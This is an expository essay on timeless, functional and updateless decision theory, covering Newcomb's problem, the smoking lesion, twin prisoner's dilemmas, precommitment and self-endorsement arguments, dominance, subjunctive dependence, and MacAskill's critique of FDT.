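# Timeless, functional and updateless decision theory

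## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Timeless decision theory (TDT), functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are three closely related theories of rational choice. An agent who follows any of them treats her decision as the output of a computation that may also run outside her head, and picks the output that leads to the best outcome. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published TDT in 2010. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented TDT's successor, FDT.

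Philosophers had two standard theories of choice before timeless, functional and updateless decision theory appeared. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how well off the agent can expect to be, given that she performs them. The two agree about most ordinary decisions but disagree about a small family of puzzles. The newer theories arose from the suspicion that each standard theory gets some of these puzzles wrong.

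### Expected utility

In both CDT and EDT, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act.

An example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, shows why the weighting matters. A student notices that, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, she will have more fun if she doesn't study. Not studying therefore "dominates" studying, meaning that it is better in every state she has listed. The argument is bad because passing depends on studying. Suppose her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, and let the utilities be 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing,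 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

In general, for an act *a* and possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing on the philosopher James Joyce, treat the rival theories as sharing this formula and differing only in how they interpret the word "if". The difference doesn't matter for the student, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. It matters in Newcomb's problem, where a choice can be evidence of an outcome it doesn't cause.

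### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Dollars stand for utility throughout.

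| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. She asks how likely the million is, given that she one-boxes, and how likely it is, given that she two-boxes. The predictor's record supplies the answers, 99% and 1%:

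- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum in their discussion of EDT, a slip; they have the right figure a page or two later, when they do the same sum for FDT.)

An agent who follows CDT points out that the money is already in place, or already missing, and that nothing she does now can alter it. Call the probability that box B is full *p*. This is the same *p* whichever act she considers:

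- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever *p* is. She therefore takes both, and since the predictor could follow this reasoning, she will typically find box B empty.

One might suspect that the conflict depends on a predictor with uncanny powers. It doesn't. Let the predictor be right with probability *q*, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when

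*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,001,000 + *q* × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so the condition becomes (2*q* − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000. This holds when *q* is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) states the condition more generally. If *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, EDT favours one box when the agent's estimate of the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The predictor's reliability does not affect the CDT calculation.

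The case for taking one box rests on the track record. The agent's only aim is money, and nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Defenders of taking both boxes have an argument that goes a little beyond the arithmetic. A friend who could see into box B and wished the agent well would advise taking both if B were empty, to get at least the thousand, and would give the same advice if B were full. The agent therefore knows what a better-informed adviser would tell her, and it seems odd to act against that advice because she hasn't yet received it. Philosophers have argued over the two answers for more than fifty years, by the count in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, without reaching a consensus.

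### Causal graphs and the "do" operation

Comparing these theories with their successors requires stating them exactly, and the most convenient notation for CDT is the causal graph, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to her act and another from her predisposition to the prediction, because the predictor has studied that predisposition. The prediction determines the contents of box B, and no arrow runs from the act to the box. The act and the contents together determine the payout.

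Observing a variable on such a graph is different from setting it. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand tells you nothing about the weather. Pearl's "do" operation represents setting a variable. To compute do(Act = one box), the agent cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act, sets the act to "one box", and recomputes only what lies downstream, which here is the payout. The prediction and the contents of box B keep the probabilities they had. If she instead conditions on "Act = one box", she leaves the arrow in place. Her act is then evidence about her predisposition, and therefore about the prediction, so the probability that box B is full rises to 99%.

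In that notation, Yudkowsky and Soares write the two theories as follows, where *x* is what the agent has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the expected value of V under the stated conditions.

- **EDT:** choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | Obs = *x*, Act = *a*)
- **CDT:** choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | Obs = *x*, do(Act = *a*))

The agent needs only a probability distribution over the variables to apply the first rule, but she also needs the graph to apply the second. Under both rules, she conditions on her observations before comparing acts. This seems harmless here because she has observed nothing relevant to what is in the box. The two rules give the same answer when every correlation between her act and the rest of the world comes from the act's own effects.

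EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain she won't perform, such as taking one box when she is certain she will take both, because a conditional probability divides by the probability of its condition. Yudkowsky and Soares leave acts of probability zero out of the comparison. Following Wolfgang Spohn, they note that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own actions will therefore do whatever she already expects to do. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 above apply only if she starts with some doubt about her choice.

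CDT predates Pearl's graphs. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, later printed as Stalnaker (1980), Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen". On his view, a two-boxer who fails to get the million has no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, because a different choice would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the proposal into a theory. Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and Joyce each produced a variant. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, proves that their formulas coincide under fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that there is a definite fact about what would follow from each act. In the cases below, they all agree with the "do"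 version.

### The psychological twin

Predictors of human choice are rare, so one may wonder why the answer to Newcomb's problem matters. Lewis replied that people often face the problem in the form of the prisoner's dilemma.

A prisoner's dilemma between twins raises the same issue as Newcomb's problem. An agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. A follower of CDT defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting adds $1,000 either way. Her twin does the same, and each receives $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because she takes her own cooperation as excellent evidence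 that her twin will cooperate too.

The payoffs are those of the table above, and Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem. In his version, a prisoner can take or decline a thousand dollars. She also gets a million if and only if the other prisoner declines his thousand, and nothing she does now affects whether he will. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction that she will decline. Lewis argued that this prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't influence it, and that nobody needs to think of it as a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could warrant a prediction of her choice. Lewis thought the best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and watch what it does, and the other prisoner, who faces the same choice, is a replica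 of sorts.

A poor replica is often accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. The threshold is 50.05% when the stakes are a thousand and a million, and it changes with the stakes. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has a more everyday case, with prison terms instead of prizes. Each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner serves eight years. Suppose the agent is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent and 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses, so EDT favours silence. CDT favours confession, which shortens her sentence by at least a year whatever her partner does. Lewis conceded that when the resemblance is too weak to reach the threshold, both theories recommend defecting and the puzzle disappears. He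 still thought prisoners' dilemmas "deplorably common in real life", and he would have defected in all of them, however alike the partners.

### The smoking lesion

The usual reason for not adopting EDT, even though it recommends one-boxing and cooperation, is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms.

In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion causes people to love smoking, and in 99% of those who have it the lesion also causes a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent can neither detect the lesion nor do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke? (Tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted a real-world hypothesis of this shape, with a gene in place of the lesion, evidently in the belief that people who accepted it would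 carry on smoking.)

A follower of CDT smokes, since smoking adds $1,000 and doesn't change her chance of cancer. A follower of EDT, by the usual account, refrains. If smokers have the lesion and abstainers lack it, her calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem: $990,000 given that she refrains, $11,000 given that she smokes. Yet refraining doesn't lower her chance of cancer. She gives up a pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the lesion, though her choice has no effect on whether she has it. Most people who consider the case find this foolish, including many who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

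Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells worked out in most detail. It holds that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. An agent who notices this desire (the tickle) already has all the evidence about the lesion that her act could provide, so EDT lets her smoke.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that Lewis and John Pollock objected to this defence because some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and a theory of rational choice ought to cover them too. The defence also applies to Newcomb's problem, which is a problem for anyone who favours EDT because it wins the million. If the predictor relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so under EDT she takes both boxes. This doesn't follow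 if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate objection to the smoking lesion problem, which they call "badly confused". In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters an EDT agent from smoking would not exist. To restore it, the problem has to place her among people who use a different decision rule, and she must not know this or her own tastes. They keep the case because of its place in the history of the subject, and it is best treated as a simple example of a correlation that an agent ought to ignore.

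Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem together set the puzzle behind the newer theories. Someone who faced both many times would do best, on average, by taking one box and smoking. But an agent who follows CDT takes two boxes and smokes, and one who follows EDT takes one box and abstains. Adding the tickle defence to EDT leads to the same choices as CDT. Gibbard and Harper, as Yudkowsky and Soares report them, held that no rational agent could consistently take one box and smoke. In each problem, something her act cannot affect has already settled whether she gets the million, and she can then take a sure thousand. If the thousand is worth taking in one case, it is hard to see why she should leave it in the other.

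Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gave a reason to distrust the parallel between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. A follower of CDT would sign a binding contract to take only one box if it took effect before the predictor made a forecast, because signing would make the million far more likely. But she would refuse a binding contract never to smoke, even one that took effect before any cancer had spread, because signing it could not affect the lesion. By her own causal standards, then, the two problems differ in a way that matters to her choice, though the CDT calculation no longer reflects that difference once the predictor has left.

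## Reasons to choose the output of a decision procedure instead of an act

A CDT agent who signs a contract before the predictor studies her will very probably get the million. Defenders of the newer theories think she could get it without a contract if she asked a different question in front of the boxes. CDT and EDT agents ask which physical act is best, while an FDT agent asks, in the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

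### Types and tokens

Choosing an output instead of an act rests on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "box" appears ten times on a page, the page has one word *type* and ten *tokens* of it. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this distinction to decisions. When a CDT agent weighs her options, she imagines changing one token, her own physical act at that moment, whereas an FDT agent imagines changing the type, the output of her decision function for her situation, and every token of that output changes with it.

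In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, both players go through the same decision process. A CDT agent imagines changing her choice while her twin's stays the same. An FDT agent thinks that her reasoning will lead both twins to the same choice, so she compares a million dollars each if both cooperate with a thousand each if both defect, and cooperates.

In Newcomb's problem, the other instance of the agent's decision procedure is in the predictor's model of her, so she imagines that box B is probably full if she takes one box and probably empty if she takes both. In the smoking lesion problem, nothing works out what she will decide, so she imagines the same risk of cancer whether she smokes or abstains, and she smokes. She therefore one-boxes and smokes, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose.

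Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe an agent, on this view, as one instance of a decision algorithm, combined with particular beliefs and desires. She isn't shopping among algorithms. She asks how the one she is already running should conclude. (How alike two procedures must be to count as the same is a hard question, and the next section takes it up.)

Choosing the output of a decision procedure can matter even when nobody predicts anyone else's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody goes unless they are already convinced that the other nine will. In a group of FDT agents, each reasons that the others are working through the same problem in the same way. All ten therefore vote, purely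 out of self-interest, and each gains $999,000.

An obvious objection is that an agent cannot control what her decision procedure returns for a given input, because that is a matter of logic, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT has the same problem in a deterministic world, where the agent will make only one bodily movement but must still imagine making others. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that control requires an open future. But it is much less clear how to reason about an output that would conflict with mathematics than about a movement that would conflict with the past and the laws of physics.

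Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online tutorial that defends these theories, uses an example from the computer scientist Gary Drescher to challenge the idea that the past is always beyond one's control. If you raise your hand, you settle whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead, by physical law, to your raising it. That is a proposition about the past whose truth depends on what you do now. A two-boxer can accept this and still point out that "there is a million dollars in the box" is not a proposition about anyone's later choice.

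### The argument from precommitment

Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, challenged one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone accepts the dominant act. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers with the two binding contracts from the end of the last section:

1. A CDT agent would pay for the contract to take one box, but not for the contract never to smoke.
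2. If the two problems were alike in everything that matters to choice, she would value the two contracts alike.
3. So the problems differ in something that matters to choice.

A causal decision theorist can accept this conclusion and still take both boxes, because in her view the difference between the problems disappears once the predictor has left. Yudkowsky adds a premise to support one-boxing. The predictor foresees people who one-box spontaneously as easily as those who bound themselves to do so, so both find a million dollars. He argues that if everyone who performs an act fares the same no matter when she decided on it, then a theory whose followers pay to decide early is "dynamically inconsistent", meaning that they want to block a choice that they will later want to make.

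The best reply, which Yudkowsky sets out himself, is that the agent's preferences haven't changed. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted. A CDT agent, by contrast, prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 both before and after the prediction. She signs the contract to influence the predictor, which she can no longer do once she is in front of the boxes. On this reply, deciding early and deciding late are different acts because they have different effects.

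The reply is coherent, but following it can be expensive. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent who expects Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves box A behind. If she later gets an unexpected chance to dismiss the assistant, she pays another $100 to do so, even though she believes the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty.

Yudkowsky uses a case he calls Newcomb's Soda to argue that the causal theorist's excuse proves too much. Participants in a trial drink one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal chances. One soda causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns the drinker $1,000,000 after the study, while the other causes an unconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. Participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla receives an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had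 drunk the matching soda.

A follower of EDT at the ice-cream counter expects 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 if she picks chocolate and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 if she picks vanilla, so she picks chocolate. But if she could bind herself before drinking, her choice would be no evidence about the soda. She would then expect $501,000 from vanilla and $500,000 from chocolate, so she would bind herself to vanilla. She could defend the switch by saying that the same decision gives different evidence at different times. Few people would accept this, and Yudkowsky thinks it unfair to reject her excuse while accepting the causal theorist's excuse that the same decision has different effects at different times.

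The causal theorist still has a principled reason for treating the excuses differently, since she thinks that choices should depend on their effects and not on the news they give. Newcomb's Soda is a bigger problem for another explanation of why people might take one box and smoke. Nozick later suggested that people weigh causal and evidential expected utility together, and that the million at stake on the evidential side outweighs the thousand on the causal side. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing and chocolate have the same evidential advantage, $799,000, and the same causal cost, $1,000, so no fixed weighting can favour both one-boxing and vanilla. Yet three of the four friends whom Yudkowsky asked chose that combination, one of them after first saying chocolate. Four people are too few to show how common the combination is, but their answers show that it can appeal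 to people who have never heard of FDT.

Both TDT and FDT recommend taking one box and choosing vanilla, with or without a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that whatever is worth precommitting to is also worth doing, predictably, without the precommitment. Precommitting takes foresight and often money, and it doesn't help someone who learns of the predictor too late. These are good reasons to want to be an agent who needs no contract, but they may not make it rational to leave the thousand dollars behind. That depends on whether getting richer on average shows that one has chosen well, which a later section discusses.

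### The argument from self-endorsement

A related argument concerns the choice of a decision theory itself:

1. An agent who follows the correct theory of rational choice has no reason, by that theory's own standards, to stop following it.
2. An agent who follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem does have such a reason.
3. So CDT is not the correct theory.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) supports the claim about CDT with the example of a program that will soon face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each, mutual defection is worth 1 to each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. If the program can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT favours a rewrite that makes it cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after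 the copying, it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own and does not change itself, so both defect.

A CDT agent would therefore replace CDT with what Arbital calls "Son-of-CDT", not with FDT. In Arbital's example, an agent gains the power at 7am to change how she decides. She will want her later self to take one box if the predictor scans her brain at 8am, but both boxes if it scanned her at 6am. She will also want to cooperate with a clone made after 7am and defect against one made earlier. The 6am predictor is just as accurate as the 8am one, since it foresees the change. But she will treat the two differently from then on, because her decision to change can *cause* only the later prediction.

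A correct theory can recommend abandoning itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence reads a parent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any sensible parent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would do so, and this doesn't discredit thinking about consequences. Yudkowsky therefore limits the test of whether a theory endorses itself to fair problems, roughly those in which people who make the same choice get the same result however they arrived at it. Passing the test is also little evidence that a theory is correct. Arbital gives the example of a rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option, which would endorse itself because "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before its rivals in the alphabet.

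Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT recommends its own replacement but deny that this is a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this view, that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time, to Simon Burgess, in a 2004 paper, and to Joyce, in a 2015 conversation. A passage from Joyce's book on causal decision theory, quoted on Arbital, gives a reason for it. Rachel takes the thousand and gets nothing more, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would rather have been Irene's type, but she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The million was available to Irene and never to Rachel, who took the most she could get. Likewise, an agent who can still influence a prediction has an option that she will lack later, so good advice for her will change once that option is gone.

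Yudkowsky and Soares respond that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses. This is a weak reply to Joyce, since he can use the word differently. Arbital gives a better reply. Joyce has Rachel reason that she can do nothing now to alter her type, but her type is just the kind of decision she makes, and she is making that decision now. This challenges Joyce's picture of two women with different options, but it succeeds only if an agent choosing a token can properly regard herself as settling the type, which CDT's defenders deny. The self-endorsement argument shows that CDT has an awkward feature, but its defenders can accept that feature if they are willing to separate the question of how to act from that of what sort of agent to be.

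The separation causes more trouble for software, because other parties may read or copy its code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has the original code of a wealthy artificial agent and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. If it started out with CDT, it will not do so, because her forecast is based on the original code and a rewrite would not change it, and if the virus arrives, paying will be cheaper than refusing. Under some assumptions the agent would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers cannot rely on a self-improving system to repair a faulty decision theory, since anyone with the original code can confront it with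 a problem that began before the repair.

### The argument about dominance

The oldest argument for taking both boxes does not use probabilities. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty. The argument combines this fact with the principle that if one act pays more in every state, and the choice does not cause the state, a rational agent performs that act.

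Yudkowsky and Soares object that this dominance argument just restates CDT. Comparing the two acts with box B full requires imagining that the agent's act changes while the prediction stays the same. They think this is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. An FDT agent instead holds constant the link between her decision and the prediction, and finds that switching from one box to two makes her poorer. They argue that each theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, and therefore its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between the theories.

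Rearranging the payoffs shows how much of this is right. The table in the last section had a column for each prediction. The same four amounts can go in columns for whether the predictor was right:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates now. Whether an act dominates thus depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as it did for the student who reasoned that she needn't study. A two-boxer must explain why the contents of the box should be held fixed, and the usual answer comes from CDT.

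The table also undermines part of the reply. One-boxing would dominate in the FDT sense only if the predictor never erred, which would make the right-hand column impossible. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing only has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares also give EDT a "dominance" principle, but they define it as higher expected value. Dominance was attractive because it required no probabilities, and this definition requires them. Their observation that FDT agents never choose an act that is dominated in the FDT sense is no evidence for FDT, for the same reason that they give against CDT.

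They go too far, however, in calling the two-boxer's argument a mere restatement of CDT. The friend who can see into box B gives a reason for holding its contents fixed that doesn't mention causes. It is plausible that one should do what a well-informed well-wisher would be certain to recommend. This reason doesn't support the student's mistake, because nobody can yet look up her exam result. An FDT agent has to reject the friend's advice, and can add that people who would follow it rarely find anything in box B. But that reply appeals to how well one-boxers do, and doesn't show that the intuition about the friend is wrong. The dominance argument therefore has some independent force, though it cannot settle the matter by logic alone, as its supporters sometimes suppose it can.

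Arbital also objects directly to how CDT imagines alternatives. The acts an agent evaluates include the one she will perform, so her estimate for that act can be compared with what happens. A CDT agent who starts out thinking that box B is two-thirds likely to be full values two-boxing at about $667,667. She takes both boxes and finds $1,000. In Newcomb's problem she can easily avoid this error by noticing that she is leaning towards two-boxing and revising her estimate, since her estimate for two-boxing is higher than for one-boxing whatever the probability that box B is full. Arbital replies that in some other problems with predictors her revisions never settle, or settle only if she randomises, and that her estimates are then wrong again.

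### Predecessors

The idea that one's reasoning determines more than one's own act is older than TDT. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a version of it "superrationality" in 1983. Fourny (2017) explains in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that, under superrationality, ideal reasoners in the same situation must reach the same answer, so in a prisoner's dilemma they know that they will both cooperate or both defect, and they choose the better of the two. Hofstadter's procedure works only for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs. It doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, where one party predicts and the other chooses, or a predictor who is sometimes wrong. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of superrationality, and TDT's model of a shared computation can handle both cases.

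The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) for "constrained maximisation", a disposition to cooperate with people whom one expects to cooperate, even when one would gain more by cheating them. Other people can partly tell who has this disposition, and they refuse to cooperate with cheats. The disposition therefore benefits the agent causally, through its effect on people who detect it. Gauthier gave no reason why a prediction already made, or the choice of a twin in another room, should vary with the agent's choice.

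In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher held that an act can be a means to an end if the end *would* come about were one to act, even when the act doesn't cause it. He called such links subjunctive means-end relations. This is very nearly the FDT agent's reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Drescher's argument was informal, whereas TDT and FDT add a graph and a rule for calculating the value of each choice.

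Christopher Meacham (2010) and Wolfgang Spohn (2012) both published after Dai's first account of UDT, so they are precursors only of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein find two separate ideas in UDT, and each philosopher had one of them. Meacham's agent acts, roughly, on the strategy she would have bound herself to at the outset. If she still judges strategies by their causal effects, she defies an ordinary blackmailer who can predict her but pays one who has her original code. Spohn independently reached the other idea, that the agent should treat her decision, rather than her bodily act, as what she is varying. He kept to a causal graph in which the agent's state of decision causes both her act and the prediction. This graph is enough for Newcomb's problem, but unlike TDT and FDT, it can't connect the choices of two strangers who have no shared history but happen to reason by the same procedure.

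## Subjunctive dependence: what varies with the decision

When an FDT agent imagines her decision function giving a different output, she must also work out what else to imagine differently. Yudkowsky and Soares settle this with a relation they call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. The agent varies whatever subjunctively depends on her decision function and holds everything else fixed.

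### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

If two working calculators are both adding 6288 and 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. Soares and Levinstein extend this to hypothetical cases, saying that anyone who imagines one implementation of a function giving a different result should imagine the other implementations giving that result too.

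A shared history might seem to explain the match, since any two calculators on Earth have many of the same events behind them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore put the second calculator on the far side of the universe, where aliens have discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays would still match. Yudkowsky makes a related point in the discussion beneath Drescher's *A Problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), a blog post whose main argument comes later in this section. One could know the complete physical state of a calculator sent to Mars and of another sent to Venus, and still be unsure what either will display while expecting them to agree. No unknown physical cause is left to account for that expectation. The uncertainty is about arithmetic, and both displays vary with the answer. (Yudkowsky and Soares talk of a function as a thing on which both calculators depend, but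 only to simplify the exposition. They take no position on whether mathematical objects exist.)

They also treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. If it displayed something different, she would write something different, so her note depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

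The scribe's case doesn't quite fit the definition. She copies and doesn't add, so in any ordinary sense she isn't computing the same function as the calculator. Her note and the distant display are alike only in that both would be different if the output were. An FDT agent needs this broader test of whether something would vary with the output, and some objections that succeed against the "computes the same function" test don't work against it.

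### Predictors and lesions

The predictor in Newcomb's problem may represent the agent with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and she predicts that the agent will do whatever the representation does. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the prediction and the choice will always agree, like the outputs of the two calculators.

The smoking lesion influences the agent's tastes, and through them her decision. But neither the lesion nor the cancer results from computing that decision, so neither depends on her decision function.

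If the model is imperfect, the dependence is weaker but still exists. Even with calculators, a cosmic ray might strike the circuits or the observer might misread the display. In Yudkowsky's example, two of three unreliable calculators show 17 and the third shows 18. We conclude that the right answer is probably 17, as if the answer were a common cause of all three displays and the third calculator had made an error.

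Yudkowsky and Soares give no formula for weakened dependence, but it is easy to construct a simple one. Let *d* be the probability that the predictor's forecast would match the agent's output whichever output her function gave. Otherwise the forecast is "one box" with some fixed probability *g*, whatever she would do. The probability that box B is full is then:

- *d* + (1 − *d*)*g* if her function's output is "one box"
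- (1 − *d*)*g* if its output is "two boxes"

One-boxing raises the probability of receiving the $1,000,000 by *d*, so it gains *d* × $1,000,000 on average and costs $1,000. It is the better output whenever *d* is above 0.001. If the predictor tosses a coin when her model fails, a *d* of 0.98 gives 99% accuracy, and the threshold of 0.001 gives 50.05%, which is also the accuracy threshold for EDT.

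However, an accurate prediction need not depend on the decision. A predictor could be right 99% of the time with a *d* of zero if she relied on some trait that correlates with people's choices but wouldn't change if their choices did.

### Predictors that go by traits

Most real forecasts of human behaviour are probably of this kind, and the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks they undermine the case for FDT. The predictor might ask only where people come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to tempt the agent to take it. None of these methods involves running or representing the agent's algorithm, so on the most natural reading, FDT treats the match between forecast and choice as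 a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Yet FDT was motivated in large part by the wish to justify one-boxing, and that wish didn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts.

Several people who replied to MacAskill thought that taking both boxes is plainly right when the predictor goes by nationality. An Englishwoman who knows the method knows that her box is empty, and leaving the thousand dollars behind won't make her Scottish. In fact EDT gives the same advice, because her choice tells her nothing about the forecast that her nationality hasn't already told her. To make the two theories disagree, MacAskill has to suppose that she doesn't know the predictor's method or doesn't know whether she has the relevant trait. The case then looks very much like the smoking lesion. (Past behaviour is less clear. If the agent's earlier choices came from the same procedure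 in similar circumstances, imagining a different output now may require imagining different choices then.)

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories and commented on MacAskill's draft, accepts that FDT agents will take both boxes against some accurate predictors. He distinguishes problems in which the choice is evidence about the prediction from those in which the prediction depends on the agent's function, and sees no reason why FDT should recommend one-boxing in both. This position is consistent, but it means that an FDT agent disregards one-boxers' track record against a predictor who goes by a hidden trait, even though that record would be just as good. Her defenders must therefore argue that what matters is whether the million depends on her decision, rather than how well one-boxers have done.

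MacAskill's next objection is that the line between correlation and prediction isn't sharp, yet FDT's advice changes abruptly there. One of his two arguments for this starts with a physical condition, like the lesion, that causes both a tendency to take one box and the presence of the money. In this case an FDT agent takes both boxes. He then imagines that a person checks for the condition and fills the box if she finds that it will produce a one-boxer. MacAskill presumes that FDT now favours taking one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a person should matter so much.

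A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as Vaniver, answers that FDT's advice doesn't change, because the condition still comes before the decision and doesn't vary with it. That seems right if the go-between only checks for a gene. But if the "condition" is the agent's whole brain state, and someone works through it to find out what she will do, that person is modelling her decision and the advice does change. A machine that did the same modelling would have the same effect, because the modelling is what changes the advice.

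The other argument is harder to answer. It considers a long series of cases in which the condition gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor who models the agent's brain. Somewhere along the series, an FDT agent must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it is implausible that a tiny physical change should make the difference.

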